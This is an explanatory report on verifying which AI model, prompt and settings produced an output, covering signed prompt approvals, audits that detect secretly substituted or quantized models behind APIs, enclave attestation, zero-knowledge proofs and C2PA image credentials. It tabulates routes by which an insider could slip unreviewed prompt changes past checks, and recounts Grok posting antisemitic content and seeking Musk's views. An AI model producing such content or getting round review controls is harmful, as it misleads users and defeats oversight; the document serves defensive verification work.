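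3. The loader, the program that reads the prompt into the chatbot, computes the hash again and checks both signatures. Without a valid approval it refuses the file and keeps using the last approved one.
4. The server writes the hash in force into the record of every answer.

The approval should contain more than the hash. An example with invented values, again with hashes cut to eight characters:

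```
{"file_hash":"7c41e0b2","product":"reply-bot","replaces":"d95a31f8","version":42}
```

If the approval did not name the product, an insider could take a prompt that reviewers had approved for an internal test and load it into the public bot. The version number stops anyone from reloading an old prompt that has a known fault but still has valid signatures. The loader accepts only a higher number than the current one, so to undo a bad change the reviewers have to approve the earlier text again as version 43. This takes time in an emergency, so a company may want a plain fallback prompt that the loader always accepts.

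Many prompts are templates with gaps that software fills in for each conversation. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks code repositories, describes xAI's published prompts as templates of this kind. The template's hash stays the same whatever text is inserted, but that text is also part of the model's input. The record therefore needs one hash for the template and another for the completed prompt.

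Ruth Hallam's signature on the quarterly report's record also covers the policy file's hash, but she has probably never opened the file. A verifier who wants to know who approved the instructions needs the reviewers' signatures on that hash as well.

### The May change under this scheme

Since xAI did not say how the person avoided the review, several routes are possible:

| What the insider does | Does the new text reach users? | What the answer records show |
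|---|---|---|
| Edits the prompt file on the server | No, the new hash has no approval | The old hash |
| Overrides the review in the code repository | No, the override does not create the reviewers' signatures | The old hash |
| Gets two reviewers to sign without reading | Yes | The new hash, with an approval from two real reviewers |
| Signs with two reviewers' keys | Yes | The new hash, with an approval in the names of two people who never gave it |
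| Replaces the loader or its list of reviewers' keys | Yes | Whatever the insider's software writes |
| Leaves the file alone and adds text through other code | Yes | The old template hash, though the hash of the finished text differs if the server computes it honestly |

xAI's description best fits an edit on the server or an override in the repository, and the loader would have blocked both. It would also have blocked the February change, if the employee really acted alone. But if that employee had asked two colleagues and they had agreed, the line about Musk and Trump would have gone live with valid signatures.

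An insider who holds the reviewers' keys can get a change through by forging their approvals, but if all approvals go into an append-only log, the reviewers can find the forgeries there. An insider who controls the loader is a worse problem, because that person also controls the records. To detect this, outsiders need evidence the server's operator cannot fabricate, such as a statement signed by the hardware about what it loaded (see "Proving which model produced an answer").

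A company could also begin with a loader that records hashes and blocks nothing. Even that would have helped xAI in May. xAI gave the time of the change as "approximately 3:15 AM PST", but California was on daylight time, so the change came at about 10:15 or 11:15 UTC. With a hash in each record, xAI could have found the first affected answer and counted the others.

### Published prompts and prompts in use

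xAI did publish its prompts. In November 2025 its repository held those for Grok 3, Grok 4, the reply bot and a feature that explains posts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a nonprofit's comparison of AI companies. It also held the text that xAI puts in front of requests from developers who reach Grok through its programming interface (API).

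But two months after the promise, the repository was already incomplete. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* recounts that late on 7 July, xAI updated code that runs before the reply bot, and the bot began to post antisemitic content and Nazi references. According to a copy of xAI's explanation on the website *Groks instructies*, this lasted 16 hours and the underlying language model was not involved. xAI partly blamed an instruction that began "You tell it like it is". The software developer Simon Willison searched the repository's history for this sentence and did not find it. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* advised the company to publish each new prompt there automatically.

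Publishing the prompt automatically would prevent forgotten updates, but readers would still see only a copy, and the server could load something else. If each answer included the hash of the prompt in use, users could check it against the file on GitHub and notice an accidental mismatch. But a dishonest operator could send the published file's hash with every answer while using a different prompt.

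The dates in a repository prove little either, because Git lets authors enter any date. In *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison describes arranging Anthropic's published prompts as a Git history with made-up commit dates, to make the changes easier to browse. He says the dates are fake, but a company could use the same feature to make a late publication look on time. A timestamp from an outside service or a witnessed log would expose the backdating.

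Users can also ask the chatbot for its prompt. When a user got Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, to print a prompt in July 2025, Willison could not rule out that the model had found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. He was more confident in a ChatGPT prompt because several different requests returned the same text. Matching results are reasonable evidence of the wording, but they can't show that the prompt contained nothing else.

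xAI appears not to have kept the repository current in 2026, though this is hard to confirm. An undated SourcePulse page lists the repository as one year old and last changed six months ago, although its summary still calls the repository "actively updated". Since xAI began publishing the prompts in May 2025, this suggests that the last change was around the end of that year. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also lists published system prompts among Anthropic's strengths. The prompts in use have probably changed during the six months in which the repository did not, since xAI edited them twice in the weeks after the July incident alone, but an outsider cannot check.

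### Tools, filters, sampling and search results

A verifier who knows the weights and the prompt still needs the tool definitions to say exactly which system produced an answer. These definitions list the outside functions the model may call, for example to search the web or send an email, and specify their inputs. Rewriting a tool's description can change when the model uses it. Anthropic's published prompts omit these descriptions, as the Future of Life Institute notes. The published prompts also apply only to the company's website and apps, not to its API.

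API providers may also add text to the prompts that customers send. In August 2025 Willison asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the date through the API, without any system prompt, and got the right answer. Adding his own system prompt did not remove the date. If a provider adds text this way, a developer who pins her prompt file has pinned only some of the instructions. The company in the running example avoids the problem by running a downloaded model on its own server.

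Filters are separate programs, often small models, that check questions and answers and block some of them. A stricter filter can turn an answer into a refusal even if the main model and the prompt stay the same. Sampling settings can also change the answer. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the settings control how the software chooses among them. At a temperature of zero it takes the most probable piece each time, while higher temperatures make unlikely choices more common.

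Retrieved documents are the hardest part to fix in advance. In July 2025, xAI found that Grok 4 searched the web when asked for its surname and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked what it thought, it searched for statements by xAI or Musk. xAI added instructions against this and published them on GitHub. A reviewer could not have signed a hash of those search results beforehand, so the server can only hash what the search returned and keep a copy.

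A product name is also too vague to identify a model version. From 1 to 14 November 2025, xAI quietly sent a growing share of users' requests to early builds of Grok 4.1, so two people using "Grok" at the same time could reach different models.

### Testing whether the deployed agent is the documented one

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines six common company claims, the first of which is "The deployed agent is the one we documented." An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending emails. To support the claim, the record of each run must identify the model, the matching version of the tool definitions and every control around the model, and all of these must agree with the versions in force. One such control is an approval gate, which holds back an action until someone approves it. A configuration file alone isn't enough, because it shows what an agent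 could do but doesn't record its actions.

Together with the components above, this gives the following list:

| Identifier in the run record | When it is known |
|---|---|
| Root hash of the model's manifest | At release |
| Hash of the prompt template and its approval | At release |
| Hash of the tool definitions and version of the tools' code | At release |
| Versions and settings of the filters | At release |
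| Hashes of the approval gate's rules and the execution policy, which limits the agent's actions | At release |
| Build number of the serving software | At release |
| Hash of the finished prompt, including inserted text | During the run |
| Sampling settings and random seed | During the run |
| Hashes of retrieved documents and tool results | During the run |

A company can combine everything known at release in one signed system manifest, just as a model manifest combines the model's files. Each run record then needs only the system manifest's hash and the values from the run. A different manifest hash contradicts the claim for that run, and a missing one leaves the question open. The quarterly report's record identifies the model, the policy file and the input but omits tools, filters and sampling, so it cannot support the claim even if everything in it is accurate. Relying on matching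 hashes also requires trusting the server, so Zhao wants every such claim to name who writes the records.

The documentation used in the comparison is no more complete. In July 2026 NIST published AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard for public documentation of AI models and datasets. The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters. Amironesei and Dunietz leave whole systems to future work because they consider documentation practices for systems less mature. The definition excludes filters because NIST found no principled reason to include some system components and omit others. A cryptographic signature is optional even for the model. The documentation need only contain enough information to determine whether a given model is the one it describes.

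Zhao objects that the draft has no defined field for approval gates or execution policies, and has proposed to NIST that model documentation include the matching tool definitions. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and may make the next version final. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes slightly further, since companies that sign it agree to include the system prompt in their report on each model. The NIST draft allows extra fields, so a company could add the hash of a system manifest. But without a common definition of what belongs in the manifest, companies might differ on whether the hash covers the filters.

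## Proving which model produced an answer

The server's signature on the quarterly report's record shows that the company issued the report and claimed to have used a particular model. It doesn't show which weights ran. Customers who buy answers through an API have the same problem, because they receive only text. The provider can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, or to a copy of the right model with its weights rounded to fewer bits.

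A provider can offer evidence by signing its answers, by running the model in hardware that reports what it loaded, or by letting others check the computation. Otherwise, customers can only test the service from outside.

### Testing a service from outside

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often at lower prices and in countries the official providers do not serve. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses that each offer one model) from three popular services. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends specially written questions and estimates from the replies which known model is answering. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this check, and three more deviated substantially from the official model.

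Another method, Model Equality Testing, compares the distribution of an endpoint's answers with that of a reference model. A mismatch shows that the endpoint behaves differently from the reference model, but not why.

A failed fingerprint test suggests substitution but does not prove it, and Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusions about the sellers' intent or the other 14 services. Users have reason to worry whatever the cause, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, through Google's own API and about 37 percent through the three resellers.

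A service that replaces the model on every request is fairly easy to catch. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) collects 50 answers to each of five questions, and with these 250 requests it distinguished honest service from substitution in all 240 pairings of 16 models. A provider that uses a cheaper model for one request in ten is much harder to detect.

TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this harder case. The auditor needs her own copy of the advertised model, which she uses to score every answer from the service. For each token, or piece of text, the model gives a probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal, s. The model's full set of probabilities also gives the expected surprisal, H, and its variance, σ². The score of an answer adds these up over all its tokens:

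z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Answers from the advertised model usually score near zero. Another model tends to produce some tokens to which the advertised model assigns very low probability, which raises the score. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, but these shift all scores together. The auditor therefore finds the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. She flags the service if that count is higher than an honest provider's settings would produce.

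With 200 requests, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9 percent of the time at each of 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute model produced a tenth of the answers, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, running on the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. The test never detected it when it produced a tenth of the answers, and detected it only 7 percent of the time when it produced a quarter.

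Rounded weights are a further problem, because the rounded model is so close to the original. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), whether an audit can detect them depends on the model and the test questions. The paper gives the number of requests needed as

n = ln(1/δ) / (ε·q)

where ε is the share of answers from the altered model, q is the chance that one such answer gives it away, and δ is the accepted risk of missing it. If ε is 0.1, q is 0.3 and δ is 0.05, the auditor needs about 100 requests. If q falls to 0.1, she needs 300.

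All these tests judge a service over many requests. They cannot settle which model wrote one particular quarterly report.

### Signed answers and signed reasoning

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes an extension to existing APIs that lets a provider sign each answer together with the request:

1. The customer's software adds a field to the request that asks for a signature. It can include a nonce, a random value that ties the signature to this request, and can require the service to return an error if it cannot sign.
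2. The provider puts the request into canonical JSON and hashes it together with the nonce.
3. It hashes the answer in the same way and signs both hashes, usually with Ed25519.
4. The customer's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the provider's public key.

Chatbots usually stream an answer, sending it in small pieces while the model is still writing. For this case AEX uses a hash chain that starts from the request. Leaving out some fixed labels, it works like this:

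```
chain_0 = H(r ‖ e)
chain_1 = H(chain_0 ‖ H(1 ‖ piece_1))
chain_2 = H(chain_1 ‖ H(2 ‖ piece_2))
```

Here r is the hash of the customer's request, and e is the hash of the request that the provider executed. They are equal if nobody changed the request. Suppose the answer is sent in two pieces, "Sales rose in Asia" and "but fell in Europe". If someone between the provider and the customer drops the second piece, the customer's software computes chain_1, but the provider's signature covers chain_2. If the provider also signs intermediate values, the customer can verify that the part she received is genuine even if the connection breaks.

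Many requests pass through intermediaries that add default settings or rewrite the prompt. AEX lets each trusted intermediary sign a receipt containing the request's hashes from before and after the change. The customer can then tell an announced change from a secret one, but must still decide which intermediaries to trust.

AEX takes little compute to run. In a prototype with a simulated model on one computer, the median time to verify an answer was between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds. But Guan states that the signature does not prove which weights the provider used or that the provider added no hidden prompt.

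*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) adds the hash of the weights to each signed answer, along with the time and a sequence number. It was an individual's proposal to the IETF and expired on 2 October 2026. The hash would commit the provider to a specific claim, which a customer could use against it if the claim proved false, but the provider's server would still write the hash. The design also includes a signed statement that ties the signing key to the deployed weights, with room for a report from the hardware, which is the only part that does not rest on the provider's word.

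Anthropic and Google already sign reasoning blocks, the passages in which a model works through a problem before it answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes these signatures, based on the companies' documentation. When a customer's software sends a reasoning block back to Anthropic as part of a longer exchange, the signature lets the API check that Claude generated it. The signatures also work when customers reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Google's signatures also cover requests to use a tool, and Gemini 3 Pro returns an error if a required signature is missing.

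These signatures protect an ongoing exchange from altered reasoning. Ansari stresses that they let the provider recognise its own material but do not prove its origin to third parties. They also do not cover the whole path from prompt to final answer, so a shareholder could not use one to check the quarterly report.

### Answers signed in an enclave

On an ordinary server, the operator controls both the model and the signing key. An enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that can sign a statement identifying the software loaded in it. The operator can start this software but cannot read or change its memory from outside, so the software can hold a key that the operator never sees.

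Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, use enclaves to let regulators test AI agents without seeing the developer's weights. Their prototype combines Intel's TDX, which isolates an entire virtual machine, with the protected mode of an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The evidence for one answer builds up as follows:

1. The processor hashes the software it loads into the enclave. This hash is called the measurement.
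2. The software creates a signing key inside the enclave. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and vouches for the public key. A verifier can trace the processor's signature to Intel's certificates.
3. The software hashes the model's weights once per run, and the GPU supplies its own signed evidence.
4. For each answer, the software produces the signature

Sign('InfAtt', H(w, x, y), GPU_Att)

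where w stands for the weights, x for the input, y for the output and GPU_Att for the GPU's evidence. The verifier checks the signatures, compares the measurement with the value she expects and compares the hash of the weights with that of the claimed model. The attestations add less than 1 percent to the running time. KNOX also records what an agent does (see "Signed logs of agent actions and what they leave out").

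The processor measures the software, which hashes the weights. A faulty or malicious program could hash one set of files and load another, and the processor would still sign the program's measurement. Somebody therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to a program with the expected measurement. The software should also hash the weights the same way the developer does. If it uses the root hash of the signed model manifest, a verifier can trace the answer back to the developer's signature (see "Signing model files: the OpenSSF standard").

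The formula needs to include the input, x. Suppose employees wrote the quarterly report themselves and told the model to repeat it word for word. A signature over only the weights and the output would make the text look like the model's own work. Because the signature also covers x, an auditor with access to the prompt would see that the model had been told to repeat the text. She could not tell from the signature how many earlier drafts the company had thrown away.

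Verifiers also need a trustworthy list of expected measurements. Apple publishes one for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for the user's own device. Apple enters the measurement of each production release in an append-only log and publishes the software images for researchers to inspect. A user's device sends its request only to servers that can prove they run a logged release. To run a version that spies on users, Apple would have to log it where researchers could find it. The check is designed to protect privacy and happens before the device sends its request, so it doesn't give the user a signed answer to show someone else.

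Enclaves can also make gateways more trustworthy. A gateway forwards each request to one of several AI providers, and a dishonest operator can secretly choose a cheaper provider than the customer wanted. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, run the code that chooses the provider inside an enclave. For example, a customer might allow provider B only if provider A times out. The enclave then signs a record of the providers it tried, the reported usage, the expected price and a hash of the response. A prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves completed 30 live requests. The AI provider remains outside the enclave, so the record shows which model the gateway requested but not which one the provider ran.

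Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the chip maker and the secrecy of the attestation keys, which sign the hardware's reports. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that extracted such keys from some enclave hardware by intercepting the traffic between the processor and its memory. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign convincing reports about an enclave that does not exist. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access. Duddu and colleagues also exclude such attacks from the threats they consider.

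This exclusion is reasonable if the worry is a remote hacker or a careless cloud customer on the same server, but it is a serious weakness if a shareholder suspects the company, which has physical access to its own server. Evidence from an enclave in an independent data centre would be more convincing to her.

### Re-running the model

The company in the example uses a downloadable model, so its auditor can obtain the same weights. She can then generate the report again with the same prompt, sampling settings and random seed. If the new text has the same hash, she no longer needs to trust the server. But the hash will often be different even if the company was honest.

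The reason is rounding. Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every step, so the order of additions can change the result. A machine that keeps three digits computes 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, then adds 100, it gets 101. A GPU adds up thousands of numbers for each value in the model, and the order can depend on the type of GPU and on how many other requests it is processing.

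These tiny differences rarely affect the text, because one token is usually much more probable than the others. But if "rose" and "grew" are nearly tied, rounding can determine which one the model picks. According to *LLM-42* (2026), most of the divergence comes after the first different token, since the model bases each new token on the ones before it. A single different word is enough to make a hash comparison fail.

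A provider can remove the variation by changing its software. LLM-42 generates text at normal speed, recomputes it in a fixed order before releasing it, and rolls back if the results differ. *MarginGate* (2026) saves work by rechecking only the steps where the top candidate tokens have nearly equal scores. Its output was repeatable after rechecking 18.56 percent of steps for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.05 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. MarginGate covers only text generated at temperature zero.

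The auditor can also accept small differences and measure their size. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, and the auditor compares each token in the answer with the prediction of a trusted copy of the model. The trusted copy predicts each token from the provider's preceding text, so one mismatch does not cause later ones. An honest answer differs at a few tokens where the top candidates were nearly tied, whereas an answer from a model with 4-bit weights differs more often. Within 300 tokens, the method separated the two with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a randomly chosen 4-bit answer scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one more than 99.9 percent of the time.

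A twelve-page report has several thousand tokens, so this method could test a single report, which the black-box tests cannot do. A close match also gives the shareholder most of what she wants to know, because it is strong evidence that the text came from the claimed model, even if the company ran the model on another machine.

If the company could choose the seed afterwards, it could generate hundreds of drafts and keep the most flattering one. To prevent this, it could derive the seed from that morning's checkpoint of a public log. The auditor also needs the full prompt, including confidential sales figures. For closed models, only the developer and its partners have the weights, so an outside auditor cannot run the check.

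Auditors can catch a dishonest provider by checking only a sample of its answers. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses verifiable computation to audit randomly chosen requests. Each audit detects reduced precision with a probability of at least 1.3 percent, and a different model with a probability above 40 percent. If a provider reduces precision on every request, about 230 audits give a 95 percent chance of detecting it. The paper puts the false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000 per request, which would mean at most a 0.23 percent risk of a false alarm over 230 audits. The per-request rate is an estimate, because the experiments covered only thousands of requests.

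### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights but keeps them secret. For each answer, its software translates the model's calculations into equations and produces a proof that they all hold for the committed weights, the input and the output. A verifier can check the proof on an ordinary computer. She does not have to trust the server or the chip maker, because a provider that used other weights could not, in practice, produce a valid proof.

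The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. Several papers from 2026 report measurements. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* covers the small GPT-2 models with a context of only 16 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports a test of zkLLM, an earlier proof system, on the larger Llama-2-7B. *Sable* presents a new system and compares it with others, including zkGPT from 2025.

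| Proof system | Model | Hardware or setting | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 16-core CPU, number of tokens not stated | 21.8 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 32 CPU threads, 16 tokens | 104 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 32 CPU threads, 16 tokens | 526 s |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | Complete inference | 388 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One GPU | 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token |

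For a model with 32 billion parameters, Sable's rate is 15 to 24 milliseconds per token. If that rate held for a 5,000-token report, the proof would take one to two minutes. Per parameter and token, zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds on a 13-billion-parameter model, 40 to 64 times as long as Sable, although Sable's faster GPU accounts for some of the difference.

Sable does not hide the weights, so it suits open models better than closed ones. FlashProve, a system in the same comparison, is zero-knowledge and takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter per token. It ran on an H100 with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

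Even the fast systems take far longer to prove an answer than the model takes to produce it. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A GPU that sustains 2 × 10^14 operations per second would need about 0.01 picoseconds per parameter per token, so by this rough estimate Sable's proof takes 50 to 75 times as long as running the model. A company could accept that for four quarterly reports a year, but hardly for every message to a chatbot.

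*NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer, and the proof for each part of a layer is under 4 kilobytes. Its measurements are for small layers, where one common type of part took about 6.3 seconds to prove. The other type, attention, takes longer as the model grows and is the main obstacle to using the method on large models.

The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks only part of the calculation. The provider puts the intermediate results into a Merkle tree and reveals those along selected paths through the network. Committing to the results for Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds, with about 3.4 MB of proof data. Checking less makes the protocol faster but weakens the assurance, because an error outside the revealed paths can go unnoticed.

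All these proofs identify a model by a commitment to its weights, not by its product name. With an open model, anyone can compute the commitment from the published weights. With a closed model, the proofs show only that the same secret weights produced each answer, and customers have to trust the developer that these weights belong to the model it advertises.

### What providers offer

Ansari compared academic proposals with the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as it stood on 22 May 2026. He looked for certificates that bind an individual output to its input, the weights and the enclave, much like the KNOX signature. He found several academic designs but none in production at the four vendors. He estimates that they are roughly five to ten years away.

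None of the four offered zero-knowledge proofs either. Google and Amazon rent out enclaves as general cloud infrastructure, but did not make them available to customers through their model APIs. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, since the technology exists, and expects that integrating it could take two to three years. He rates signed reasoning and tool calls as ready for use, though only in the form that the provider itself can check. A second rater who reassessed seven of his 20 mechanisms was more cautious on this point.

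Some smaller providers, such as Phala and NEAR AI, already go further by signing the hashes of a request and its answer with a key generated inside an enclave. How much this proves about the model depends on whether the measured software also checks the weights. The physical attacks of 2025 also apply to these providers' hardware.

The company in the example doesn't have to wait for a new product. If it adds the random seed and sampling settings to its record, its auditor can compare the draft with a trusted copy of the model. The comparison works only on text the model wrote, so if Hallam corrects a paragraph before she signs, the company has to keep both versions.

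## Signed AI images: Content Credentials

Providers rarely sign their models' text in a form that outsiders can check. Several sign images and video, because a media file has room for extra data that travels with it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its signed metadata Content Credentials. According to C2PA, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic formed the group in February 2021, and Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024.

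Software that follows version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (2026) checks only whether provenance data belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering. The specification rules out judging whether the data is "good" or "bad", so the standard does not detect fakes.

### The parts of one file

Suppose that the company wants a cover picture for its quarterly report, and a designer makes one with an AI image generator. The generator's software writes a C2PA manifest into the image file. In simplified form, with an invented company and invented hashes cut to eight characters, it looks like this:

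```
ASSERTIONS
  c2pa.actions     created, source type trainedAlgorithmicMedia
  c2pa.thumbnail   small copy of the picture
  c2pa.hash.data   hash of the image bytes: 61d09a4e
CLAIM
  written by       Example Image Studio
  c2pa.actions     3fa1c86d
  c2pa.thumbnail   b80e57f2
  c2pa.hash.data   d4427b19
SIGNATURE          over the claim, with the signer's certificate
TIMESTAMP          2 October 2026, 09:20 UTC
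```

An assertion is a labelled statement about the file. C2PA's implementation guidance requires at least one assertion about actions, which states whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. If the new file has content from the start, C2PA also requires a source type. The AI label is the source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", which means that the content is the output of a generative model. The term comes from a vocabulary of the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

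The claim names the program that wrote it and lists the hash of every assertion. The program puts the claim into a canonical form and signs it with the signer's private key. A timestamp from an outside service lets verifiers accept the signature after the certificate has expired.

The hash in the third assertion, which C2PA calls a hard binding, ties the manifest to the image. It covers the bytes of the file except the manifest, since a hash cannot cover data that includes itself. A verifier checks the signature on the claim, then hashes the assertions and compares the results with the hashes in the claim, and then hashes the image bytes and compares the result with 61d09a4e.

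If a forger changes the source type to that of a camera photograph, either a hash or the signature no longer matches, as with a signed model manifest. If the forger copies the whole manifest into another picture, that picture's bytes don't match the hash in the manifest. Saving the same picture at a lower quality also makes the check fail, because the hash depends on the image's bytes rather than on what people see.

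The signer doesn't vouch for everything in the file. For example, a photo's ordinary metadata may include a GPS position, and the hard binding can reveal later changes to it. But C2PA holds the signer responsible for the position only if the signer also puts it in an assertion. Otherwise, an intact file shows only that the position hasn't changed since signing.

The company could also attach Content Credentials to the report. The format supports PDF files, and version 2.3 added support for plain text. In plain text, software writes the manifest as a string of invisible Unicode characters, which is lost if someone retypes the text.

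### From the generator to an editing program

The designer now opens the picture in an editing program and crops it. The program keeps the generator's manifest in the file and adds its own:

```
ASSERTIONS
  c2pa.ingredient  parent of this picture,
                   hash of the generator's manifest: 7be03d51
  c2pa.actions     opened (the ingredient above), cropped
  c2pa.hash.data   hash of the new image bytes: 0c95e2fa
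CLAIM, SIGNATURE, TIMESTAMP
```

An ingredient is an earlier file that went into the current one. C2PA gives the example of a newspaper that crops a photojournalist's picture. A collage would have one ingredient for each source image. The editor's manifest contains the hash of the generator's manifest, so the two form a hash chain. If someone deletes the AI label from the generator's manifest, its hash no longer matches the 7be03d51 stored in the editor's manifest.

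However, the verifier can't repeat every check. The cropped file doesn't contain the original bytes, so she has nothing to compare with the generator's hash 61d09a4e. She can confirm that the generator's company signed a claim about some picture, but she has to trust the editing program's record that the designer opened this one, unless she obtains the original file and compares the two files herself. Each further edit adds another software maker she has to trust.

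The designer can also break the link altogether by taking a screenshot of the AI picture and opening it in the editing program. The recorded history then begins with the screenshot, so the AI label will be gone even though the program's signature is valid.

### The trust list

Anyone can create a key and a certificate in the name of "Example Image Studio", so a viewer program needs a rule for which certificates to accept. C2PA maintains a trust list of the authorities that issue certificates to makers of signing hardware and software, and a second list for timestamping services. These are X.509 certificates, the type websites use. C2PA (2025) says it preferred established technology to new inventions so that existing systems could adopt the standard easily.

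If a signature's certificate comes from an authority outside the list, the viewer has no reason to believe the name, even if the hashes and the signature are all correct. This happens when a small developer signs images with a homemade certificate. The list also covers products and their makers, not the people who use them. A trusted credential on the cover picture links it to the generator's company and the maker of the editing program, but neither signature identifies the designer.

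### Who signs, and whether the credential names the model

IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that OpenAI and Google's Gemini both put the AI label in a C2PA manifest. Meta AI uses the same IPTC vocabulary but writes the label into ordinary metadata, where anyone can change it without breaking a signature. By C2PA's own count, over 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of the standard in February 2026, but that figure doesn't show what share of AI images have a credential.

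Signing is not always consistent, even within one product. For The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a journalist checked a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and found a credential that listed OpenAI as the issuer. The download button preserved the credential, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it. A forum post, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, reports that downloads with Sora's visible watermark had no C2PA data, although OpenAI says all Sora videos have it. The post describes one user's test, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since.

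The standard doesn't require a credential to identify the model. The claim must contain the name of the program that wrote it, but a version number is optional and may belong to the application rather than the model behind it. A company could replace its image model, and the new credentials could look the same as the old ones. The model field in the quarterly report's record is more specific because it holds the hash of the model's manifest.

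### Nikon's revoked certificates

A camera can sign a false statement even if nobody has stolen its key. The Z6III was the first Nikon product to support the company's authenticity service, which was aimed mainly at media organisations and at creators who need a high level of trust. Once the owner installs a certificate, the camera adds Content Credentials to its photos.

In September 2025 a Z6III owner, Adam Horshack, got around this protection with the multiple exposure mode, which merges several shots into one. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes the method:

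1. He took the memory card, with an unsigned raw image on it, out of another camera and put it into a Z6III that had a certificate.
2. He selected the unsigned image as the first of two exposures.
3. He took the second exposure with the lens cap on, which produced a black frame.
4. The camera merged the two in a mode that favours the lighter parts of each, so the black frame left the first image visible. Then it signed the result.

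The image showed the words "Hacked by Horshack!" and passed the online verification tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard. Horshack also got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane by converting the picture to Nikon's raw format and inserting it into a raw file from his other Z6III. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed photo was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photo of a screen.

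The cryptography worked, since the camera used its own key and the hashes matched the file. But the firmware signed an image from the memory card as if the certified camera had taken it. A safer design would record that image as an ingredient, so that a viewer could see it had no credential.

Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, the day after PetaPixel's first report (PetaPixel, *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*, 2025). The suspension only stopped more users from installing certificates. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had already issued (Digital Camera World, *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*).

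Even after this, other checking sites went on accepting the falsified images, as heise online's *Photo news* points out. A revocation works only if the viewing program checks for it, and Nikon doesn't control those programs.

The revocation also affected honest photographers. Timestamps couldn't show that their older signatures were on genuine photos, because false ones could have come from the same cameras in the same weeks. A news agency that still wanted to rely on a signed Z6III photo would need other evidence, such as the raw file or the photographer's account.

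### Credentials lost on platforms

Credentials are lost far more often than they turn out to be false. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA marker to eight large social platforms. According to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, all eight removed the marker, and only YouTube added a notice, which it placed in the video's description.

A platform can also read the marker, show a label of its own and then delete the data. For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), a journalist at the publication Indicator created more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 percent of the items. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or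 14 percent. In an earlier audit, Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts. The two audits used different material, so the higher figures in 2026 are only weak evidence of progress.

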